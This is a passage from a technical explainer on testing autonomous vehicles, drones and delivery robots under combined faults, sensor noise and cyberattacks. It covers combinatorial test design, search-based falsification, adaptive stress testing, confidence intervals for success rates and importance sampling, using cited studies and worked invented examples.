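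The savings are larger for bigger systems. With seven parameters that can each take three values, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible tests. The smallest sets that Ahmed and colleagues' program generated were much smaller:

| Combinations covered | Tests | Bench time at 12 minutes per test |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 14 | 2.8 hours |
| Every three | 49 | 9.8 hours |
| Every four | 148 | 29.6 hours |
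| All seven | 2,187 | 437.4 hours |

The times assume each test runs once. Running each test 100 times to measure a success rate would take 280 hours, even for the pairwise set.

The case for small sets rests on evidence that most software failures involve few parameters. Ahmed and colleagues cite one earlier study in which a single parameter triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. In other studies, combinations of up to four triggered every failure.

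These percentages may not apply to a vehicle in a closed loop. A parameter in such studies is usually an input or a setting with a few possible values. A disturbance also has a starting time, a duration and a strength, and the pedestrian example shows how much a tenth of a second can matter. A test list that specifies only "fault on" and "attack on" can include the right pair of disturbances but miss the timing that makes them dangerous.

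Ahmed and colleagues' own experiment used 37 programs from a train control system and 1,368 faulty versions of them, each with one injected fault. The tests combined different input values to reveal that fault, so "pairwise" referred to two inputs, not two faults. To learn how two faults interact, a tester has to include the faults themselves in the combinations.

### Safety and security tests on one shuttle

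In *Combined Safety and Cybersecurity Testing Methodology for Autonomous Driving Algorithms*, Malayjerdi, Roberts and colleagues (2022) designed a joint safety and security test campaign for iseAuto, a low-speed shuttle developed at Tallinn University of Technology. They point out that testing safety and security separately makes it hard to tell whether an attack caused a failure or the driving software would have failed anyway, so their method uses the same scenarios and success criteria for both.

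The researchers built digital copies of the shuttle and its surroundings in CARLA and connected them to the Autoware driving software. The shuttle had to overtake a slower vehicle. They recorded whether the shuttle finished the manoeuvre, collided, came within 0.5 m of the other vehicle, or braked suddenly in either lane.

The researchers first ran 50 versions of the scenario six times each without an attack, which took 8.3 hours. The shuttle could not overtake safely when the other vehicle moved faster than 2.5 m/s and started more than 25 m ahead. The researchers then narrowed the range to five speeds and three distances and planned 50 runs of each of the 15 combinations. This gave them a baseline for the attack tests and avoided conditions in which the shuttle usually failed without an attack, where an attack could have shown little further effect.

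The attack added false lidar points from the roadside. The researchers varied four properties, including how long the attack lasted and where the shuttle was when it began. Each property had three values, so testing all 81 combinations, at 50 runs each and about 100 seconds per run, would take 112.5 hours. They instead chose nine combinations in which every pair of values from different properties occurs once, which cuts the time to 12.5 hours.

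Nine tests can estimate the average effect of each property only if the properties don't interact strongly. Nine results have eight independent differences among them, and estimating the effects of four properties with three values each uses all eight, so none are left to estimate interactions. If a long attack is harmful only at a particular position, some of that harm will appear as an effect of another property. Testers can check for this by running a few of the 72 combinations they left out.

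This design combines traffic conditions and an attack in the same run, so it can show whether an attack is more dangerous at certain speeds or distances. But it doesn't compare runs with and without a hardware fault or added sensor noise. "Safety" here means the shuttle's ordinary ability to overtake.

None of these studies tests a vehicle under all eight combinations of faults, noise and attacks, with each either present or absent. Piazzesi and colleagues ran attacks and faults separately. Liu and colleagues paired sensor failures, Fei and colleagues paired changes to a robot's images and surroundings, and Dan paired software faults. Malayjerdi and colleagues varied traffic and an attack. Homaei and colleagues' simulated drones faced attacks and measurement noise together, but every run contained the noise, so the experiment can't show whether it made the attacks more or less harmful.

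## Searching for the worst case

A fixed list of combinations, such as a pairwise set, specifies every test before the first run. A search instead uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones, so it can gradually find the timing and strengths that do the most harm.

Write a test as a vector

v = (s, f, n, a),

where s stands for the scenario settings, f for the fault, n for the noise and a for the attack. Each part can contain several numbers, such as a fault's starting time, duration and size. Let V be the set of permitted tests and M(v) the mission margin, which is negative when the mission fails. The search tries to

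minimise M(v) over every v in V.

If the same test can give different results, M(v) has to be an average or some other summary of repeated runs.

### How the bounds decide the answer

Suppose the delivery robot brakes for a parked bicycle when its lidar reads 1.5 m. Its stopping distance s depends on the paving. Noise adds n metres to the reading, an attack adds a metres, and a computing fault delays the brake command by f seconds. At 2 m/s, the robot stops with

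M = 1.5 − s − n − a − 2f

metres to spare. A negative value means that it hits the bicycle. The table gives two sets of invented bounds.

| Setting | Narrow bounds | Wide bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 1.0 to 1.2 m | 1.0 to 1.2 m |
| Noise | 0 to 3 cm | 0 to 3 cm |
| Attack | 0 to 15 cm | 0 to 15 cm |
| Delay | 0 to 0.05 s | 0 to 0.1 s |
| Lowest possible margin | 2 cm | −8 cm |

Both columns describe the same robot, which never hits the bicycle within the narrow bounds but can hit it within the wide ones. Testers therefore need a reason for each bound. They can base the bound on delays on measurements from the onboard computer, and the threat model should set the bound on the attack.

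Very wide bounds on the search make failure almost certain. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. A search that can move other cars freely will find this collision no matter how good the driving software is.

### Harmful, likely and varied failures

Testers may search for the most harmful failure, the most likely failure or a varied set of failures, and a search designed for one of these goals may do badly at the others. The most harmful failure is the test with the lowest margin, and the most likely is the most probable test with a negative margin. To find a varied set, testers have to reward each failure for being different from those already found.

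Which failure counts as the worst depends on how testers define the margin. Under the temporal-logic rule described earlier, a robot that breaks down halfway along its route has a far lower margin than one that touches an obstacle. A search for the lowest margin would therefore find breakdowns and could miss collisions. Testers can avoid this by running a separate search for each condition.

An attack has no natural frequency, so its likelihood is hard to define. Testers can still hold the attack constant and search for the most likely faults and noise that make it succeed. Some searches combine likelihood with severity. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) rewards both, so its result depends on the weight given to each.

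*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding failures from estimating the probability of failure. Finding one failure, even the most likely one, doesn't give the total probability of failure.

### A genetic algorithm step by step

A genetic algorithm improves a group of tests over several rounds, called generations:

1. Draw the first tests at random from within the bounds.
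2. Run each test and score it, for example by its margin.
3. Select tests with good scores as parents.
4. Recombine the parents, taking some settings from one and the rest from another.
5. Mutate the new tests by changing a few settings at random.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out or the scores stop improving.

In the bicycle example, two harmless tests can produce a harmful one:

| Test | Stopping distance | Noise | Attack | Delay | Margin |
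|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 1.2 m | 0 cm | 15 cm | 0.02 s | 11 cm |
| Second parent | 1.1 m | 2 cm | 2 cm | 0.10 s | 16 cm |
| Child | 1.2 m | 2 cm | 15 cm | 0.10 s | −7 cm |
| Child after mutation | 1.2 m | 3 cm | 15 cm | 0.10 s | −8 cm |

The child combines the first parent's wet paving and strong attack with the second parent's long delay. Mutation then finds the worst case, which neither parent's settings could have produced.

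Recombination works well here because each setting lowers the margin independently, but it is less effective when two settings have to match. For example, if a fault is harmful only at the moment a pedestrian steps out, combining the fault time from one test with the pedestrian from another usually misses that moment. Testers can prevent this by specifying when the fault starts relative to the pedestrian's step.

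Every new test has to be run. On a bench like ADDT, at 12 minutes a run, 15 generations of 20 tests would take 60 hours, or 300 hours if each test were run five times to average out chance. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, try to reduce the time spent on runs by adding a program that learns from quick, approximate scores.

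### From a small simulator to a convoy

In *Elements of Unsupervised Testing for Software Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Hickey, Vlahopoulos and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, with 20 tests in each of 15 generations, to test a simple simulated vehicle that had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle. Each test had 23 settings. Some defined the scenario, such as the vehicle's starting point and the obstacle's position. Others determined when to drop or alter messages about the vehicle's speed and position, how many messages to change, and what values to put in them.

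The researchers gave each outcome a severity score:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Reached the target | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 0.6 |
| Stopped moving | 0.8 |
| Collision | 0.9 |
| Software crash | 1.0 |

These scores are a choice, and testers who care most about pedestrians might not rank a software crash above a collision. The algorithm also rewarded tests whose settings differed from earlier ones, and generations in which the four kinds of failure were equally common. A failed test's score for the second of these was

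(1 − √|c/t − 0.25|)¹⁰,

where t is the number of failures in the generation and c the number of the same kind. If all 20 tests fail and five of them are collisions, each collision scores 1. With six collisions, each scores only about 0.08.

Many tests in the first, random generation succeeded despite the altered data. In the last generation every test failed, with a similar number of failures of each kind. The search therefore produced the results its scoring rewarded, but the balance among failures does not show how common each kind would be in service. Fully testing the search against random sampling would also require 300 random runs.

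*Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (Hickey and Vlahopoulos, 2026) applied the approach to a simulated military convoy. The leader drove along a set path, and the follower ran the Robotics Technology Kernel, the driving software under test. The method can search scenarios and injected errors together. The demonstration used three attacks on the follower's satellite positioning: blocking its data, shifting its reported position by a constant amount, and making that position drift. The algorithm chose each attack's start time, duration and size. Each run's severity score compared measures such as speed and distance from the path with those of an undisturbed run, so a barely completed mission scored worse than a clean one.

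The attacks made the follower leave its path, run out of time or fall too far behind. In the final generation, offsets as small as 1.1 m caused failure when combined with a drift of 0.1 m/s. This drift adds a metre of position error every ten seconds, so the total error can be much larger than 1.1 m. The abstract doesn't include the duration of these attacks. The 1.1 m isn't a safety threshold, because the algorithm searched for severe and varied failures rather than the smallest harmful offset.

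Hickey and Vlahopoulos report that their method finds many more failure conditions than random injection. Their abstract gives no run counts for either method, so readers can't tell how large the advantage is or whether both had the same number of runs.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to find the most likely path to a failure. A learning program chooses a disturbance at each time step and receives a reward, which it tries to maximise over the whole run:

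reward at each step = log p(x)

reward at the end = 0 after a failure, or −d without one.

Here p(x) is the probability of the chosen disturbance, and d is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one gets the highest reward.

Suppose the delivery robot hits a pedestrian after either one lidar error that has a probability of 1 in a million, or three smaller, independent errors that each have a probability of 1 in 10. Using base-10 logarithms, the rewards are −6 and −3, so the program should choose the three smaller errors, which together are 1,000 times more likely.

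The miss distance needs a suitable scale. A harmless trip that has one error of probability 1 in 10 and misses the pedestrian by 1 m scores −1 − 1 = −2, which is better than either collision. If testers measure the distance in centimetres, the same trip scores −101, which is worse than either collision. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that without a useful miss distance, the program may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure. Their alternative search method, go-explore, found failures at a simulated pedestrian crossing without using the distance between car and pedestrian.

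The probabilities also have to be realistic. If the model treats missed camera images as independent, it assigns a very low probability to a long run of them, and the search overlooks failures caused by mud on the lens. The simulator has to track the mud so that another missed image is likely after the first.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, and the tests included no sensor noise, hardware faults or attackers.

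The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences. It concentrates on branches that have produced high rewards but also tries less-explored ones. With 2,000 iterations per encounter, it found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. A separate comparison gave tree search and random sampling equal computing time. Tree search found more failures as that time increased, while random sampling found none.

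Even the most likely failures were rare in practice. In some of them, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. The model overestimated how likely these events are because it left out the early warnings pilots get about nearby traffic.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that one system handled and another didn't. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, succeeded, which came from ten of the situations. They also found 39 paths with the opposite result, from 22 situations. Testers could use the same method to compare a robot with and without a hardware fault and look for attacks that succeed only when the fault is present.

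### Falsification

Falsification is the search for any test in which the system violates a stated requirement. When engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, they can calculate the margin by which the system meets it and search for tests that push that margin below zero. They don't need to know how likely the disturbances are, so they can include attacks directly in the search.

The search can use genetic algorithms, tree search or reinforcement learning, among other methods (*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, 2020). A surrogate model, which predicts the margin from earlier runs, can also help choose the next test. *AV-Fuzzer* (2020) combined a genetic algorithm with local searches and random restarts, which help when small changes no longer lower the margin. It varied only the manoeuvres of other road users.

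A margin is useful only if it changes as the search gets closer to a failure. In the earlier pedestrian example, corrupting the distance matters in only one of the robot's 5,000 readings, and corrupting any other leaves the margin unchanged. Earlier results then don't help in choosing which reading to try next, so the search is no better than guessing.

### Faults at changes of flight mode

*Avis* uses knowledge of drone software to choose when to inject sensor failures. A drone with seven sensors, each read 1,000 times a second, has 127 combinations of failed sensors and therefore 127,000 possible injections every second. But the software often responds to a failure in the same way throughout a flight mode, such as take-off or landing. *Avis* therefore focuses on mode changes, when different code takes over and may handle the failure badly.

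The tool first flies the mission without faults and records the mode changes. It then makes sensors fail around those moments, alone and in combination, before trying other times. If the drone handles one failure, later tests can add another at a later mode change. The tool also skips tests that are probably redundant. For example, if a drone has a main compass and two identical backups, the tool tests only one of the backups.

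The researchers compared four methods on two open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, and gave each method two hours per mission. Failed sensors stopped sending data and didn't recover. The tests included no added noise, bad weather or attackers.

| Method | Unsafe cases found |
|---|---|
| Avis | 165 |
| Bayesian fault injection in Avis's search order | 70 |
| Random injection | 5 |
| Bayesian fault injection in its original test set-up | 2 |

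The Bayesian method was adapted from one Jha and colleagues had used on cars. Its model took about ten seconds to assess each possible injection, so it could assess only about 720 in two hours. In the original set-up, these injections were at nearly identical moments. Changing the order raised the total from 2 to 70, so the low total was due more to the search order than to the model's predictions.

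The researchers traced the 165 cases to ten previously unknown software bugs, since one bug can cause many unsafe flights. One of the bugs caused a crash when an accelerometer failed during landing, which took less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight. They estimated that random injection would need almost ten hours to have a 98% chance of finding this bug, whereas Avis found it in one hour.

Avis also found all five known bugs that were put back into the software, each within 21 simulations. One bug made the drone fly away only if both its satellite receiver and its battery sensor failed. The Bayesian method missed that bug because its training data contained no joint failures.

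### What each method needs

| Method | What testers have to supply | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Bounds, plus realistic probabilities if the results are to estimate frequency | No particular kind of failure |
| Falsification, for example with a genetic algorithm | Bounds and an informative margin | A negative margin, often the lowest |
| Adaptive stress testing | Probabilities, control over the disturbances at each step, and usually a miss distance | The most likely failure |
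| Avis | Software that reports its flight mode, and undisturbed flights | Sensor failures that the software handles badly near mode changes |

The extra information doesn't always help. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) compared random tests with tests chosen to cover as many different situations as possible. They divided the situations into 216 types and put seven software faults into a simple simulated car, one at a time. In the same computing time, the guided method covered about 170 types and the random one about 78, but the two revealed the faults about equally well. The researchers had chosen faults that were easy to trigger. Guidance probably helps more when failures are rare, as in the ACAS X tests.

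### Checking a discovered failure

Once a search finds a failure, testers should check whether the vehicle could have avoided it. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) counts a test as realistic only if at least one safe way of driving exists from its starting state. If a pedestrian steps out 0.8 m in front of the delivery robot, which needs 1 m to stop and has no room to swerve, testers learn nothing about its software from the collision. The disturbances also have to be possible, both separately and together.

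Next, testers compare the failure with a golden run of the same test. Tian and colleagues criticise earlier camera-fault tests for omitting this step. Testers should also use the log to confirm that the fault occurred.

Testers can repeat a simulated run exactly by saving the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random choices. Hawkins and Alexander used one seed for the map and another for events during the drive. Small timing differences can remain in tests of autopilot software, so Avis replays each fault at the same interval from a mode change instead of at the same clock time.

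An exact replay shows that a failure is reproducible, but not that the disturbances usually cause it. Suppose a search runs 300 tests, and each has a 1% chance of failing through unlucky traffic alone. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Testers should repeat the failing test with new random seeds to see how often it fails.

They can then remove disturbances one at a time. In the bicycle example, the worst test within the wide bounds combines wet paving, noise, an attack and a delay:

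| Test | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything present | −8 cm | Collision |
| No noise | −5 cm | Collision |
| No noise or attack | 10 cm | Safe stop |
| No noise or delay | 15 cm | Safe stop |
| No noise, dry paving | 15 cm | Safe stop |

The collision requires the other three conditions but not the noise. Testers can now also reduce the strengths of those three conditions. On wet paving with the full attack, any delay over 0.075 seconds causes a collision, which gives engineers a more useful target than the original 0.1 seconds.

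The result of this reduction can depend on the order in which disturbances are removed. If either of two faults is enough to cause a collision, removing one makes the other appear to be the cause. Testers should also check that each shorter test produces the same kind of failure, because removing a disturbance might turn a collision into a timeout.

Testers can then run the reduced test on a hardware-in-the-loop bench and, if it is safe enough, on the real vehicle. Saved seeds can reproduce the simulated traffic but not small timing differences in a real computer, so testers need to replay the test several times. They should also try slightly earlier and later injections before dismissing a failure that doesn't recur.

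### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure shows only that the tests it ran were safe. If only one of the delivery robot's 5,000 readings is critical, a campaign that corrupts one random reading in each of 300 trips has about a 94% chance of missing it. A guided search may do better, but it can also search the wrong part of V. In the ACAS X study, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the 82 encounters in which they found no failure were safe or the search had missed one. Their tree search approaches the best answer as the number of runs grows without limit, but this gives no guarantee after 2,000 runs.

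Exhaustive testing can bound the worst case if the set of tests is finite and each test always gives the same result. Running every single-frame fault on Jha and colleagues' list would identify the worst one for that simulated drive. It wouldn't cover longer faults, combinations of faults or other traffic.

Continuous settings have infinitely many values, so a bound also needs a mathematical argument. In the bicycle example, increasing any of the four settings lowers the margin, so the margin is lowest when all four are at their maximum. One calculation at that point proves that the robot stops with at least 2 cm to spare everywhere within the narrow bounds.

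Testers can sometimes make a similar argument from a grid of tests. If each extra second of delay reduces the margin by at most 2 m and they test delays 0.01 seconds apart, every untested delay is within 0.005 seconds of a tested one, so its margin can be at most 1 cm lower. The argument fails if a slightly longer delay makes the software miss a whole camera image, because the margin can then drop suddenly.

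Li, Sifakis and colleagues use related reasoning to choose critical tests for driving software. Software that passes a critical test should also pass easier tests of the same kind, provided it meets certain assumptions about sensible driving. The tests revealed defects in four open-source driving programs, including accidents that depended on precise speeds and positions.

Formal verification extends such arguments to more complicated systems. Model checking examines every possible state of a mathematical model, while theorem proving derives a safety property from the model's rules. Lee and colleagues note that both can prove the model contains no violations, but are difficult to apply to large systems. Engineers therefore often simplify the model or verify only part of the system. A failed attempt at a proof does not show that the property is false.

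The proof covers only what the model includes. The 2 cm bound for the delivery robot assumes a stopping distance of at most 1.2 m. If wet leaves increase that to 1.3 m, the same noise, attack and delay make the robot hit the bicycle.

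## How to read a reported success rate

Most driving software is too complicated to verify by proof, so testers count outcomes. They report k successes in n valid runs, usually as the percentage k/n. This percentage depends partly on luck, so a second campaign with the same software and the same kinds of trips would probably give a different one. Readers want to know the true success rate p, the share of runs that would succeed if the campaign went on forever.

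### From a count to an interval

Piazzesi and colleagues ran each fault five times in each scenario. If the delivery robot succeeds in four of five runs, its observed success rate is 80%. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit this result reasonably well. The Clopper-Pearson method calculates each end of a 95% interval separately.

For the lower end, it finds the true rate at which four or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

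5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 28%.

For the upper end, it finds the rate at which four or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 99.5%.

This result could therefore have come from a robot that fails on most trips or from one that hardly ever fails. The 95% means that if testers repeated the campaign many times and calculated a new interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

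Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval. With p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, it is

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The Wilson interval adds correction terms that matter most when n is small:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% | 28% to 99.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
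| 55 of 100 | 45% to 65% | 45% to 64% | 45% to 65% |

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that the Wald interval can extend past 100% and has zero width after a perfect result. Ten successes in ten runs would give an interval of exactly 100% to 100%, as if the robot could never fail.

A larger sample doesn't always make the Wald interval more reliable. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the interval contains the true rate. If a robot fails in 0.5% of runs on average, a nominal 95% interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 runs but only 79.2% with 592. For 40 runs or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval.

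The Clopper-Pearson interval is usually wider than the Wilson interval, but *MCPA* (2019), which applies these methods to computer programs, found that it was the only one among the intervals it compared that guarantees at least the stated coverage whatever the true rate is. Clopper-Pearson therefore suits a safety claim, while Wilson is a good choice for describing ordinary results.

The same success rate can support different conclusions depending on the number of runs. On the ADDT bench, 54.58% of overtaking attempts succeeded when the car lost a tenth of its camera frames, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs. If about 55 of 100 runs succeeded, the Wilson interval would be 45% to 64%, and a company that requires 60% couldn't tell whether the software meets its requirement. If 550 of 1,000 runs succeeded, the interval would be 52% to 58%, and the software would clearly fall short.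 Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs.

The confidence interval around a success rate accounts only for random variation from testing a limited number of runs. If the simulated robot brakes better than the real one, more runs will narrow the interval around a success rate that is wrong for the real robot.

### When 300 runs count as 19

The formulas assume that runs are independent. If testers replay one trip 300 times in a deterministic simulator with the same random seed, the 300 runs provide no more evidence than one. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that repeating identical conditions gives some information about variability but doesn't show how a system performs across the conditions it could meet.

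Shared scenarios cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the delivery robot drives each of ten routes 30 times. A route with a narrow corner may cause failures on many of its 30 runs, so each further run on that route adds little. If outcomes on the same route have a correlation r, and each route has m runs, the effective number of runs is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With r = 0.5, the 300 runs carry about as much information as 300 / 15.5 ≈ 19 independent ones. If half the runs succeed, the interval widens from about 44–56% to about 29–71%.

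*VoLo* (2026), a study of robots that carry out long handling tasks, reports Wilson confidence intervals for success rates based on 42 trials per system (14 tasks with three starting positions each). These intervals treat the trials as independent, so they are too narrow if a robot tends to either succeed or fail from all three starting positions of a task.

To avoid this, testers can use many routes with few runs on each. They can also calculate one success rate per route and base the interval on the variation between routes. The second method shows how uncertain the result is, but it can't provide information about untested routes.

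### Comparing two versions on the same trips

Shared scenarios make a single success rate less certain, but they help in comparisons. If two versions of the software face the same traffic, pedestrian and injected fault, an unusually hard trip affects both.

Take 100 matched trips with these invented results:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 79 | 1 |
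| Old version fails | 9 | 11 |

The old version succeeds on 80 trips and the new one on 88. Their separate Wilson intervals, 71–87% and 80–93%, overlap. A test that ignores the matching gives about a 12% probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally reliable.

A paired test uses only the ten trips on which one version succeeded and the other failed. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to succeed on such a trip, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1, in either direction, would be 22/1,024, or about 2%. The same 100 trips therefore give much stronger evidence of an improvement when testers keep track of the pairs.

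The robot trials in *VoLo* also used matched starting positions, but the paper reports only separate intervals. The intervals for three variants of its own system overlap heavily, so it claims no significant difference between them.

In a closed loop, runs of two versions of a system can diverge soon after the start, even with the same seed. If one version brakes earlier, the car behind it reacts, and the traffic differs from then on. The comparison remains fair if both versions start from the same randomly chosen conditions, but matching the runs removes less of the chance variation once they diverge.

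### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose the robot completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is pⁿ. To claim a success rate of at least p with 95% confidence, testers need enough runs that a robot with a lower rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing all of them:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p.

For a success rate of 99%, this gives 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so testers need 299 clean runs. The table uses *FaultGene*'s estimate of 12 minutes per bench run.

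| Claimed success rate | Clean runs needed | Bench time |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 6 hours |
| At least 99% | 299 | 60 hours |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | 599 hours |
| At least 99.99% | 29,956 | 5,991 hours, or about 250 days |

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. After n runs without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side because testers only need a lower limit on the success rate. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts 2.5% on each side, so its lower limit for the same 299 runs is slightly lower, at 98.8%.

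Testers can still support the 99% claim after one failure, but they need 473 runs in total instead of 299, and they have to plan for this before testing starts. If they instead start a new batch of 299 after each failure and report only the first batch without one, a robot that succeeds just 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing each batch and a 51% chance of passing within 14 batches.

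A good robot can also fail the test. A robot with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Testers who want a good robot to pass reliably need to plan more runs and allow a few failures.

Testing each combination of conditions separately multiplies the test time. With a fault, noise and an attack each switched on or off, 299 runs in each of the eight combinations take about 478 hours, and the 95% confidence applies only to each combination separately. To have at least 95% confidence in all eight claims together, testers can divide the 5% risk by eight, which raises the requirement to 505 runs without a failure per combination and the total time to 808 hours.

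No bench test can run long enough to confirm an accident rate as low as that of human drivers. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) puts the human rate at about 1.5 accidents per 100 million miles, a figure that fits fatal accidents rather than all accidents. By the rule of three, an automated car would have to drive about 200 million miles without such an accident to support a claim that it is at least as safe by this measure.

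### Weighting the conditions

A campaign usually contains far more disturbed trips than normal service does. To estimate the success rate in service, testers multiply the rate in each condition by the share of real missions that take place in that condition, then add the results:

P(success) = Σ wⱼ × sⱼ,

where wⱼ is the share of missions in condition j and sⱼ is the success rate there. The weights add up to 1. With invented figures for the delivery robot:

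| Condition | Share of missions | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 97.0% | 98% | 95.06% |
| One disturbance | 2.9% | 85% | 2.47% |
| All three disturbances | 0.1% | 55% | 0.06% |
| All missions | 100.0% | | 97.6% |

The weighted average barely reflects the rarest condition. If the robot failed every mission with all three disturbances, the overall rate would fall only from 97.58% to 97.53%, and both figures round to 98%. A company that publishes only the overall rate could therefore miss, or hide, complete failure in that condition, so readers also need the rate for each condition.

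The two questions also need different test plans. With 100 runs in each condition, nearly all the uncertainty in the overall rate comes from the undisturbed missions, because they have the largest weight. Testers who want a precise overall rate should add runs there, while those who want to know how the disturbances interact should add them to the disturbed conditions.

Any operational rate depends on how normal service is described. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines a car's risk as the probability that a measure of safety, such as the shortest time to a collision, falls below a limit in standard traffic. A change in the traffic changes the risk, even for the same car. Moving the delivery robot from a dry city to a wet one changes the weights, so the old 97.6% no longer applies.

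### Why the weights fail against an attacker

The 0.1% in the table includes an attack, so it depends on assumptions about how often and in what conditions attackers strike. An attacker could instead follow one robot until it rains and its lidar fails. The success rate for that trip is at most 55%, however rare the condition is across the fleet, and could be much lower because the attacker can also choose the most harmful moment to attack.

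Testers can still calculate an overall success rate for an assumed frequency of attacks. For example, an operator might want to know the rate if attackers targeted one delivery in 1,000. Testers should present the result as a scenario and state the assumed frequency, alongside the success rate under attack and the threat model. A past record without attacks doesn't justify assuming a frequency of zero.

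Including failures found by a search skews the success rate, because the search picks tests that are likely to cause harm. Adding random runs doesn't correct this. If testers pool 100 failures from a search with 900 successful random trips, the resulting 90% success rate depends on how long they ran the search. To estimate a failure probability from deliberately chosen tests, testers have to know how likely each test was to be chosen.

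### Importance sampling

The cost of plain random testing grows quickly as failures become rarer. If P is the failure probability and ε the acceptable relative error, testers need about

n = (1 − P) / (P × ε²)

runs, where ε is one standard error. For a failure probability of 0.001 and an error of 1%, this comes to about 10 million, the figure that *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives. One bench at 12 minutes a run would need about 228 years.

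Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by choosing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service and then giving each result a smaller weight. Let q(x) be the probability of condition x in service and t(x) its probability in the test. Let F(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × q(xᵢ) / t(xᵢ).

If testers choose a condition 500 times as often as it occurs, each failure there counts as 1/500 of a failure. This weighting offsets the oversampling, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average over many campaigns.

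Suppose mud covers the robot's camera on one trip in 1,000. Testers simulate 1,000 trips and put mud on the lens in half of them:

| Condition | Test trips | Failures | Weight of each failure | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | 500 | 200 | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 | 0.4 |
| No mud | 500 | 1 | 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 | 1.998 |

The raw failure rate is 20.1%, and the corrected rate is about 0.24%. But most of the corrected rate comes from one failure on a trip without mud. If that trip had succeeded, the estimate would have been 0.04%. The testers have measured the failure rate in mud quite well, but they know little about the overall rate, because half their trips were in mud, which contributes only a small part of it.

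Arief and colleagues describe a more serious risk. If a test concentrates on one type of failure and rarely or never reaches another, the estimated failure rate can be far too low while all the usual checks suggest that it is accurate.

Suppose low sun blinds the robot's camera on one trip in 100, and half of those trips fail, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the true failure rate. The testers don't know this, and their method selects low sun only once in 10,000 test trips. In about 90% of campaigns with 1,000 trips, low sun never appears, so the estimate leaves out those failures. In a campaign where it appears once and the robot fails, that failure has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate by ten percentage points. The estimate is correct on average over all campaigns, but in almost every individual campaign it is badly wrong, and usually too low.

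If the test never selects low sun, even the average is wrong. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) therefore requires the test to cover the same set of possible conditions as real service. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) combines several sampling strategies so that the test can reach several types of failure.

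Arief and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Their method first explores the system with any search that finds useful examples. A neural network then marks out a region that should contain every failure, and importance sampling estimates the probability of that region. If the region is too large, the limit is higher than necessary but still valid.

Their guarantee that the region misses no failures holds only if making a condition more severe never turns a failure into a success. This is true of the earlier bicycle example but not of many real disturbances. For example, a robot may stop safely when its camera fails completely, but keep driving and crash when the camera is only slightly faulty.

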